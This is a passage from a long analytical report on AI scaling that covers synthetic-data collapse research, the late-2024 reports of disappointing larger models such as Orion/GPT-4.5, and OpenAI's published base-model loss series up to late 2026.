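Here n is the number of observations, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise, p the synthetic share of the data, and c² a measure of how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. More data shrinks the first term but not the second. If σ² and c² are both 1 and 1 per cent of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. The first term falls to that size at 10,000 observations per input, and from there more data can at most halve the error. If 10 per cent of the data is synthetic, the same point comes at 100 observations per input.

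The team also trained a 124-million-parameter model on children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the gains from extra data. The researchers expected the gains to stop eventually, based on the theory.

The formula keeps c² fixed however large the dataset grows. If developers improve the synthetic data a hundredfold by this measure, the floor falls a hundredfold too. The formula also treats any departure from the real data as an error, which is a poor fit for pretraining on the web, because a developer who has a model rewrite a messy page wants the result to differ from the original.

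### What developers did with synthetic text

Developers mostly have models rewrite existing pages instead of writing new ones. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes a typical method, in which a model rephrases each web page as an English Wikipedia article. The rewritten pages average 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for the originals, and the training data includes both.

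The largest well-documented case of training on machine-written text is Arcee AI's Trinity Large. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), its data supplier, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, over half as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. About 6.5 trillion were rephrased web text, 1 trillion were in other languages and 0.8 trillion were code. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. If all the synthetic text went into that mix, it made up about 40 per cent.

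The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens that includes synthetic code, such as tests, explanations and translations between programming languages. Mellum2's developers found that synthetic code complements real code, particularly for smaller models.

Developers' use of synthetic text in finished models shows that they trust it, but controlled comparisons are better evidence that it helps. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) varied the synthetic share of the training data from 10 to 90 per cent for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Every mix scored higher than web text alone, which scored 13.8, and the best score, 16.8, came at 60 to 80 per cent synthetic text. The gain was far larger than the differences between repeated runs, and the main findings held for models of up to 6.2 billion parameters. However, the study concluded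 that original web text is essential for common sense and variety of language.

The type of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared about 600 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Rephrased pages helped when mixed with natural text, but model-written textbook chapters often hurt. One likely reason is that a rephrased page keeps facts from the human-written original, including rare ones, while a textbook chapter depends more on what the generator learned in training.

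The collapse theory concerns many rounds of training on synthetic text, but these experiments cover only one, in which a generator trained mostly on human text produces data for one new model. Developers are moving toward multiple rounds, because a model like Trinity Large, itself trained partly on synthetic text, may generate training data for its successors. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a recipe that uses only synthetic text.

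### Filters and outside checks

Developers rarely train on raw model output. They discard poor samples first, and a good filter can restore information lost when models train repeatedly on their own output. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Without a filter, the digits it generated degraded badly. When an outside verifier rejected poor images in each round, the final digits looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

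Their theory also shows that such early gains can stall or reverse unless the verifier is unbiased. If the true centre of a bell curve is 0, but the verifier places it at 0.2 and rejects samples far from there, the model's estimate moves to 0.2 over many rounds. A stricter verifier changes how quickly this happens but not where the estimate ends up. Filters that keep only the highest-scoring output also eventually destroy variety, according to earlier work that Yi and colleagues cite.

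Some subjects have nearly perfect verifiers, such as the code tests and proof checkers that developers already use to train reasoning models. Biographies and medical essays have no comparable check, so the filter is usually another language model, which may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text.

### When the warning holds

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another's output. A model collapses if information reaches it from a model that has no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on synthetic data does not collapse if its generator draws only on stable sources. The share of synthetic data therefore matters less than whether that data ultimately originates from real data. However, *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, a 2024 statistical analysis, found that even a mix of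 real and synthetic data needs a carefully chosen amount of synthetic text.

The warning of general degradation holds if each generation trains mainly on the unfiltered output of the one before, human text drops out, and datasets do not grow quickly. No developer has disclosed training its main models this way. The warning about rare cases is harder to dismiss, because a model could lose obscure facts or minority dialects while its average test score rises. Schaeffer and colleagues take this risk seriously, though they call the broader threat overstated. Machine-written web pages also remain a problem because nobody can reliably label them at scale, although archives collected before chatbots became common still exist.

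The warning in Nature can't be judged yet, because it concerned indiscriminate training on machine-written text over many generations, which has not happened. The popular version, that even small amounts of AI-written text would eventually poison a model, has no date and is too vague to judge. Developers' results in 2025 and 2026 count against it, but nearly all of their synthetic text started from pages that people wrote.

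## The reports of late 2024 that larger models were disappointing

In November 2024 several news outlets reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had built larger models that improved less than the companies had hoped. The outlets named particular models, so readers can check what became of each one.

### Altman on giant models, April 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, seemed to have forecast the trouble a year and a half earlier. A month after GPT-4's release, he told an audience at MIT that the field was "at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models" and that OpenAI would make them better in other ways. Meyer (2023) wrote in Fortune that ever-bigger language models were not the future. VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending* attributed the change to cost and diminishing returns, though it acknowledged that Altman had not directly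 mentioned cost.

Altman made the narrower point that people focused too much on parameter counts, as chip makers in the 1990s and 2000s had on clock speed. In the same remarks he said that parameter counts might well "trend up for sure". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees 'end of an era' in number of parameters*, he also suggested that future systems might combine several smaller models.

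The fullest correction came from Raza Habib, the head of a software company, who met Altman with about 20 other developers. Habib wrote in *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* that OpenAI's internal data showed the scaling laws still held. The company had made its models millions of times bigger in a few years and could not keep that up, so it would probably double or triple their size each year. Habib removed the account at OpenAI's request, but copies survive.

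OpenAI did then improve its models in other ways. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used the speed and price of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to estimate that it was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, give or take a factor of two. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* attributes part of the improvement in small models to distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a small one. Altman's actual remark therefore held up, but the headline version, that giant models were finished, was proved wrong in February 2025, when OpenAI released its largest model yet.

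### What employees told reporters

The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that the models behind ChatGPT seemed to be improving more slowly. Its main example was Orion, the planned successor to GPT-4. Altman had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship, according to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. It was better at language and perhaps no better at coding.

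According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, OpenAI researchers blamed the small gains on a shortage of good text, and Orion might cost more to run than earlier models. OpenAI had trained it partly on synthetic data from GPT-4 and from o1, its first reasoning model, and one employee worried that this might make Orion resemble those older models.

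Bloomberg followed on 13 November with an article that NDTV republished as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*. Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target and did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Bloomberg's sources considered it a smaller step than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Three people said that Google's next Gemini was falling short of internal expectations. One person said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have given its size and cost.

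The reports relied on a few anonymous sources, who did not all make the same claim. Nobody explained what Google had expected. The Anthropic source was more specific, because that comparison took account of the model's size, but did not say whether "should" referred to a scaling law or to what customers would pay for.

The Information also reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after 20 per cent of its training. Dataconomy's *OpenAI Orion is facing scaling challenges* (2024) argued that the other 80 per cent was unlikely to add much, because the largest gains come early. The corrected Chinchilla formula from the first section does not support that. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have a loss of about 1.904 after 20 per cent of its tokens, slightly better than the 1.912 of a finished run with a tenth of the compute. Almost three quarters of its final advantage over the smaller run would come from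 the remaining 80 per cent. The formula describes finished runs, so the figure for an unfinished one is approximate, but a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute should overtake GPT-4 about 20 per cent of the way through training.

### "There is no wall"

OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. On 14 November Altman posted "there is no wall" on X (O'Toole, 2024, *AI Quotation of the Year*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose 2022 essay was called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", replied that the reports confirmed his warning and asked where GPT-5 was if he was wrong.

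Altman did not say what the wall was or dispute any particular claim about Orion. An OpenAI employee had been more specific four days earlier, writing in a post reproduced by Marketing AI Institute that the usual scaling laws for pretraining still applied and that reasoning models such as o1 had added a second kind of scaling, in the computation a model does when it answers. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, Altman later told a Stanford audience that the data clearly supported continued scaling, though he said language models seemed much worse than people at very long tasks requiring judgement.

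Anthropic referred Bloomberg to a five-hour interview that Amodei had given to Lex Fridman. Amodei's answer was much less confident than Altman's. Bloomberg quoted him calling the scaling laws "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe, and saying he would bet on their continuing but wasn't certain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he compares training to a chemical reaction whose ingredients are network size, training time and data. If a developer increases only one, the others run out and the reaction stops.

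Fridman asked what might cause a slowdown. Amodei thought developers might run out of useful data, but he would bet against it. He expected synthetic data or reasoning models to get around the problem, and gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the game Go by playing against itself. He also accepted that models might stop improving for reasons nobody understood. He said numerical problems in training had sometimes looked like a plateau until researchers fixed them. He had seen no evidence that a new architecture or training method was necessary.

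Amodei heads Anthropic, which sells models and was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time. He also declined to give a date for Claude 3.5 Opus, saying only that "as far as we know" Anthropic still planned to have that model.

However, another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, partly confirmed the reports the following month. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that the talk of a wall was true in a very narrow sense, because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought it was false more broadly, because the methods behind OpenAI's o3 reasoning model were letting scaling continue, perhaps faster than before.

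### Orion becomes GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was trained with more computing power and data than any earlier OpenAI model, according to *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet* (Waters, 2025). In *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), OpenAI called it "our largest and best model for chat yet" and credited the larger training run with giving it broader knowledge and making it invent fewer facts. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" (Axios, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet*, 2025), but said it was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person.

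OpenAI also published scores for GPT-4o and for o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (school competition maths) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
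| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, and by a wide margin on facts, science and maths. Human testers preferred its answers in 57 to 63 per cent of comparisons, depending on the type of request. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5 in maths and well ahead of it on SWE-bench Verified, which would disappoint a developer that had spent heavily on a larger model. However, o3-mini knew far fewer facts and did worse on the freelance jobs.

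The first version of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, the safety document released with the model, stated that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI removed the line from the updated card, according to the Interconnects article *GPT-4.5*. The deleted passage, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet*, also said that the model brought no "net-new frontier capabilities".

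GPT-4.5 cost developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. OpenAI warned at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. In April 2025 it announced that it would stop offering it to them in July, because the new GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks at a much lower price.

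### Opus, Gemini and Behemoth

Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next large model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Amodei had given Fridman one reason a large model was hard to sell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about the same to run as the earlier Sonnet but was smarter than the old Opus, and he believed even the smallest new model was about as good as the old Opus. A new Opus therefore had to beat a much better Sonnet that was also cheaper than an Opus.

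Google's difficulties were less evident in its releases. Platformer reported that an experimental Gemini model reached the top of a widely followed leaderboard the day after Bloomberg's article. Google released Gemini 2.0 over the winter and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Either the company had solved its problems or its expectations had been very high.

Meta had the clearest failure, though it was not among the companies in the November reports. In April 2025 it announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with almost two trillion parameters, of which about 288 billion were active for each token. Meta was still training Behemoth, but had already used it to help train the smaller Scout and Maverick. Meta has not released Behemoth. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough,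 and that some staff doubted the gains over earlier models justified a release.

### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, nine months after Marcus asked where it was. Earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times more compute than the last, and Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend. It used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says that OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model, and that GPT-6 would probably not repeat the decrease.

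A smaller model suits this strategy because reinforcement learning requires the model to write out every attempt, and larger models cost more per token to run. With the same budget, a model an eighth of the size can make about eight times as many attempts. It is also cheaper to serve to customers.

Transformer also quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", a nickname for Anthropic's October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He called this a disaster from OpenAI's point of view. His account is plausible given the published scores. Amodei told Fridman that the updated Sonnet solved about half of the problems on SWE-bench, while GPT-4.5 solved 38 per cent on the Verified version. The gap is only approximate because the two companies may have run the test differently.

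### Why the larger models disappointed

Scaling may have produced roughly the gain that the formulas predicted, while OpenAI's staff and customers expected more. *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that compute grew about a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. In the Chinchilla table in the first section, raising compute from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.120, and raising it again to 10^26 lowers the loss by another 0.032. A run that matched the formula exactly would therefore have improved the loss by about a quarter as much as the previous step did. This explanation fits Bloomberg's comparison with GPT-3.5 less well, because GPT-3.5 was already closer to GPT-4 than GPT-3 was.

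tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tested this directly. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, which gives a rough relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores. Extended to a model with ten times the compute of GPT-4, the relationship predicts a score no higher than the one GPT-4.5 achieved. This is good evidence that scaling still worked, but it has two weaknesses. OpenAI never published the compute for either model, so the factor of ten is an outside estimate. And GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4, so some of its gain probably came from better data and training methods.

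Technical faults may also have spoiled some runs. Meta's Behemoth is the best example. The research firm SemiAnalysis attributed its problems to poor data and to Meta's design choices, including a change partway through training in how the model assigned tokens to its experts. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for its next model and that both had fallen short. OpenAI's engineers had to rebuild their systems for GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said that no single cluster of chips had enough compute, so it had to train across several, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. This shows that the run was hard, but not that it went wrong. There is no public evidence of a fault in the Claude 3.5 Opus or Gemini runs beyond the anonymous accounts.

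The remaining explanation is that reinforcement learning gave developers more improvement for their money. o3-mini's scores in maths and coding, the prices, and OpenAI's decision to build GPT-5 on a smaller model all support this. tmychow also concludes that most frontier models were smaller than GPT-4 because researchers had found much cheaper gains elsewhere in training. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, told a conference in October 2024 that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer (Platformer). Poker is a narrow game, and nobody has shown a ratio close to that for language models in general.

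This explanation could hold even if pretraining still works. A company with a limited number of chips will use them where the next dollar brings the most improvement, even if a larger model would also be better. This fits OpenAI's behaviour best, and the smaller-than-hoped gain from a tenfold run was part of the reason for that behaviour. Technical failure probably explains Behemoth. There is too little public evidence on Claude 3.5 Opus to choose between the explanations.

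### How the reports hold up

Later events supported the reports' accounts of what OpenAI and Anthropic were seeing. GPT-4.5 arrived early in 2025, as one of Bloomberg's sources had expected. It was strong on language and facts, weaker at coding than a smaller rival, and expensive to run. Anthropic never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and Clark acknowledged that larger models were gaining less on hard tests. The report about Google is too vague to judge because it left out what the company had expected.

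Neither The Information nor Bloomberg forecast that language models would stop improving, but some of their readers did. The Decoder wrote that development "seems to have hit a ceiling", partly because open models had quickly caught up with the leading ones on MMLU. But for most of that time the leading companies had not released anything much larger than GPT-4, so their rivals were catching up with a fixed target. Marcus told TIME, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, that "it seems like we are stuck". If he meant AI systems in general, he was wrong, since METR's time horizons grew at least sixteenfold between February 2025 and March 2026.

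Marcus had a better case for the narrower claim he made in February 2025 in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*. OpenAI reached GPT-5 by adding reinforcement learning rather than by making the pretraining run larger. That much of his claim proved correct, but OpenAI's published loss figures and its next base models are better evidence on whether larger pretraining runs had hit a limit or had only become worse value for money.

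Altman's claim that "there is no wall" is too vague to grade, because he never said what would count as a wall. Amodei bet that scaling, including bigger networks, more data and more compute, would probably continue for another two years. He was partly right. Models kept improving, but for much of 2025 the gains came mainly from reasoning models, which he had named as a way around the data shortage.

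## OpenAI's record of base-model loss from GPT-3.5 to late 2026

Outsiders could not settle the argument started by the reports of late 2024, because benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and everything a developer does afterwards. Base-model loss would have been better evidence, but companies treated it as a trade secret. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. They are the most direct public test of whether pretraining reached a plateau, although they come from one company and one kind of text.

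Pachocki published the loss figures because he wants developers to use the loss, along with other measurements, to agree on limits that none of them would pass until they had better ways to monitor their models. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not set a first limit or a date.

### The published values

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it holds out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is usually more predictable than prose, so these losses are below 1 and can't be compared with those in the Chinchilla table.

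A loss is easier to picture as a probability. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens that came next, so GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means about 40 per cent. For n tokens, the geometric mean is the nth root of the product of their probabilities. The table also converts each loss to bits per token, the measure of compression applied earlier to LeCun's comparison of text and vision. Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor.

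| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token | Abilities Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 | Useful written-out reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% | below 1.15 | Large advances in cybersecurity and maths |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 | Solutions to open maths problems |
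| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | 0.98 to 1.01 | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear in the last row's range, but says he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

A rise from 40 to 47 per cent in more than three years could reflect a larger improvement on difficult tokens, because much of the text in a program is easy to predict, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names. If easy tokens make up four-fifths of the text and add nothing to the loss, the remaining tokens have five times the average loss, or 4.55 for GPT-4 and 3.80 for the model at 0.76. The typical probability of the right answer on those tokens then doubles, from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. The four-fifths figure is only an illustration, but Wang, Yu and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern in maths answers.

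### A flat stretch, then a steep fall

OpenAI's chart runs from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. The flat stretch that thezvi pointed out lasts from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The exception is GPT-4.5, which scored about the same as GPT-5.5, released more than a year later.

The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, in February 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has since indicated that the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol has a loss of roughly 0.82. If GPT-5.2 was still near 0.91, the loss fell by about 0.09 in around half a year, slightly more than it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model at 0.76 is another 0.06 lower. A footnote to the post also describes a steep acceleration in 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

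Raschka says the same chart confirms his argument during 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing. That reading is generous for 2025 itself, because the models OpenAI released that year, apart from GPT-4.5, predicted the company's code about as well as GPT-4 had.

### Why the curve was flat

A flat curve could mean that larger training runs no longer lowered the loss, or that OpenAI chose not to release the models that larger runs produced. GPT-4.5 is the best evidence for the second explanation. It came from OpenAI's largest training run at the time, and its loss was clearly lower than that of models released around the same time, so scaling up still lowered the loss during the flat stretch.

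A chart of loss against release date doesn't show how OpenAI's smaller models improved. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4. In the Chinchilla formula, shrinking a model that much without changing its training text raises the part of the loss above the floor by about half, which undoes the benefit of roughly a tenfold increase in compute. If GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss, OpenAI must have found improvements in data or model design roughly equivalent to that increase in compute. The figure is rough, but OpenAI clearly used its better methods to make models cheaper instead of better at prediction.

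The chips OpenAI used to serve customers may have left it little choice about the size of its models. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, written when GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, explains that a model runs cheaply only if it fits in the memory of a group of chips with very fast connections between them. Companies then mostly had older eight-chip servers, which hold between 0.6 and 1.4 TB. A model with 2 trillion parameters needs 2 TB for its parameters alone, even at one byte each. Nvidia's newer 72-chip systems hold 14 to 20 TB, but there were too few of them.

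Nesov expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it and Microsoft had built enough of the new systems, around mid to late 2026. He thought a larger model might appear sooner, but at a high price or with strict limits on use. OpenAI's loss started falling a few months before that period, and the largest improvements came during it. The timing supports his account but doesn't prove it, because Nesov was an outsider inferring the company's reasons from hardware specifications.

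OpenAI may also have tried to train better base models and failed. Disappointing runs were reported in 2024, and SemiAnalysis wrote in November 2025 that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely released new model since GPT-4o. Some outside analysts suspect, based on the models' knowledge of events from different dates, that GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were still built on the GPT-4o base model with newer data added. If so, several points on the flat stretch are versions of one model rather than separate attempts to train a better one. A series of failed runs would mean that pretraining at that scale was difficult but would not be evidence of a limit, since OpenAI lowered the loss soon afterwards.

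These explanations don't require returns from pretraining to have vanished, but they support the weaker claim that a larger base model was poor value for OpenAI for about two years.

### What changed in 2026

According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI systems doing some of the research. *OpenAI предложила общий показатель для измерения прогресса ИИ* (2026) ("OpenAI has proposed a common measure of AI progress"), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the same account and adds that the latest models have already contributed to new model designs and training methods.

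His explanation does not separate research from compute, so it is unclear how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. If most of it did, the scaling laws held beyond GPT-4.5, but if most came from better methods, a critic could still say that gains from scale alone had plateaued. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

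Pachocki expects better methods to matter more from now on. He argues that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, and that AI systems could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He compares this to OpenAI's experience with mathematics. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and solutions then began to appear one after another in a single internal discussion thread. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly.

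The maths episode is weaker evidence than it first appears that loss is a useful measure of ability. thezvi accepts the account but points out that everything about the models improves over time, so loss would fall as mathematical ability rose even if one did not cause the other. The new model presumably also differed in its post-training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki agrees that this was not clear in advance. The thresholds in the table were therefore identified afterwards and can't yet be used to forecast what a model with a loss of 0.69 will do.

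### Is the loss a good measure?

Because OpenAI tests on code, putting more code into the training mix can lower the loss even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the routine decisions that still bring gains. OpenAI's commercial interest in programming grew in 2025 and 2026, so part of the fall in loss may reflect a shift towards code. The loss on general prose might have fallen less, but OpenAI has not published a comparable series for it.

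The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. This matters less for comparisons between models, because all the models are tested on the same text, and unusually difficult files would raise every model's loss. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent code in general.

OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If a tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the code equally well. If the new tokenizer used 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. This could have hidden a small improvement after GPT-4. The change came in 2024, so it could distort the flat stretch but not the fall that began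 with GPT-5.3, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte of text, which would remove the problem.

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. thezvi thinks this is possible but doubts it. One possible cause is leakage. Later models might have trained on code that resembles the snapshot, such as newer versions of the same files or public copies of parts of them, and would then predict it unusually well. OpenAI says it held the snapshot out of training, but near-copies are hard to find. Microsoft's result, described below, is some evidence against leakage.

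A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more accurate model either. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind showed this in a January 2026 preprint. For example, an answer might have ten tokens, nine of them easy and one that decides whether it is right. A model that gives the easy tokens a probability of 90 per cent and the decisive one 60 per cent has an average loss of 0.146. A model that gives the easy ones 99 per cent and the decisive one 30 per cent has a lower loss, 0.129, but will usually get the answer wrong. In practice, large improvements in loss tend to help with both kinds of token. By 2022 researchers had found that loss predicted scores on 74 multiple-choice tasks better than model size or training compute did.

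Base-model loss does not measure what models gain from written-out reasoning, and METR's time horizons show how much this leaves out. The time horizons grew about 60-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed. Anyone who expects abilities to follow the loss closely has to explain that growth. The fall in loss in 2026 did not obviously speed it up. Cornelißen reports that METR's November estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days), compared with 89 days in its January estimate, though the two figures are not strictly comparable.

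### The unknown floor

According to Mint, Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the lowest loss possible on its test text, and that a small drop near that minimum would represent a larger advance.

To show roughly how much this matters, the table applies the Chinchilla formula's pattern to OpenAI's figures for three possible floors. In this pattern, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor. OpenAI's models may improve faster or slower than this, since Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to much smaller models and a different kind of text. Better methods can also replace some of the extra compute.

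| Assumed floor | Increase in compute equivalent to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 | Further increase needed to reach 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 13-fold | about 6-fold |
| 0.6 | about 40-fold | about 25-fold |
| 0.7 | over 1,000-fold | impossible |

The same published numbers could therefore reflect a modest advance or an enormous one. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68, so he presumably believes the floor is lower. If the loss stopped falling at 0.65, outsiders who didn't know the floor could not tell whether the method had failed or the models had learned nearly everything that can be learned about the test text.

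### Other developers

Microsoft was the first company other than OpenAI to publish a score on OpenAI's test set, which it used with permission. According to Suleyman, whose statement thezvi reproduces, its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819. The two companies' scores are directly comparable because they use the same tokenizer, and Suleyman described the result as similar to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

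This is useful evidence against the artefact explanation, because a model that Microsoft trained separately should have done much worse if OpenAI's models had reached 0.82 only by seeing code related to the test set. The check is incomplete, since Microsoft has long had access to OpenAI's technology and perhaps to some of its methods. It also doesn't test the models below 0.8, about which the largest claims are made. Still, it shows that at least two companies now have base models well ahead of GPT-4 on this measure.

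Google gave an early sign that pretraining was improving again, months before OpenAI's loss began to fall. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's technical leads, wrote on X that better pretraining had produced a drastic jump from Gemini 2.5, as big as any the team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". Google published no loss figures, and Vinyals had an interest in praising a new product. He also credited better post-training, so Gemini 3's public scores can't confirm how much pretraining contributed. Still, his statement is hard to reconcile with a field-wide limit in 2025, because Google was reporting large pretraining gains while OpenAI's loss curve was flat.

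Chinese developers have also kept enlarging their models. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3×10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and took about 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek therefore roughly tripled its pretraining compute within about a year and a half, which a company with limited access to advanced chips would be unlikely to do if it expected no benefit. But according to the LessWrong estimate quoted earlier, the V4-Pro run used only about half the compute of the original GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether returns hold beyond the scale of GPT-4.5, where critics placed the wall.

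Anthropic and Google have not published loss figures comparable to OpenAI's. thezvi has called on both to publish theirs, and would at first accept a separate series from each company, even if the series could not be compared across companies. He also notes that Anthropic, which recently listed its shares, is legally restricted in what it can disclose until 14 December 2026.

### What a reader may conclude

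OpenAI's flagship products went almost three years without a much better base model. The chief scientist's figures now support people who said in 2024 and 2025 that pretraining was no longer driving the company's progress. But GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the models around it, so the flat stretch does not show that larger training runs had stopped reducing loss. The tokenizer change, the savings from smaller models and the possible reuse of one base model all make the curve understate the underlying progress.

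In 2026, the loss on OpenAI's code fell about 0.15 below its earlier plateau, and Microsoft's result makes it unlikely that the whole fall is an artefact. Forecasts that pretraining would yield no further improvement were wrong, at least for OpenAI. It is still unclear whether scale alone would yield any, because OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for each model.

Given that distinction, Marcus's February 2025 claim about pure scaling was partly right. He was right about how OpenAI reached GPT-5. If he also meant that a larger run would no longer produce a better base model, GPT-4.5's lower loss than GPT-4's is evidence against that, although some of the improvement may have come from two years of better data and methods.

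Pachocki's forecasts are too recent to grade. He gave no date for the abilities he expects at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and he called them transformative without saying what they would be, so almost any impressive result could seem to confirm him. He said an avalanche of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, but he set no deadline. Part of that forecast will be checkable if OpenAI keeps publishing the loss series on the same text and adds compute figures.

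## Sutskever's statement that pretraining would end

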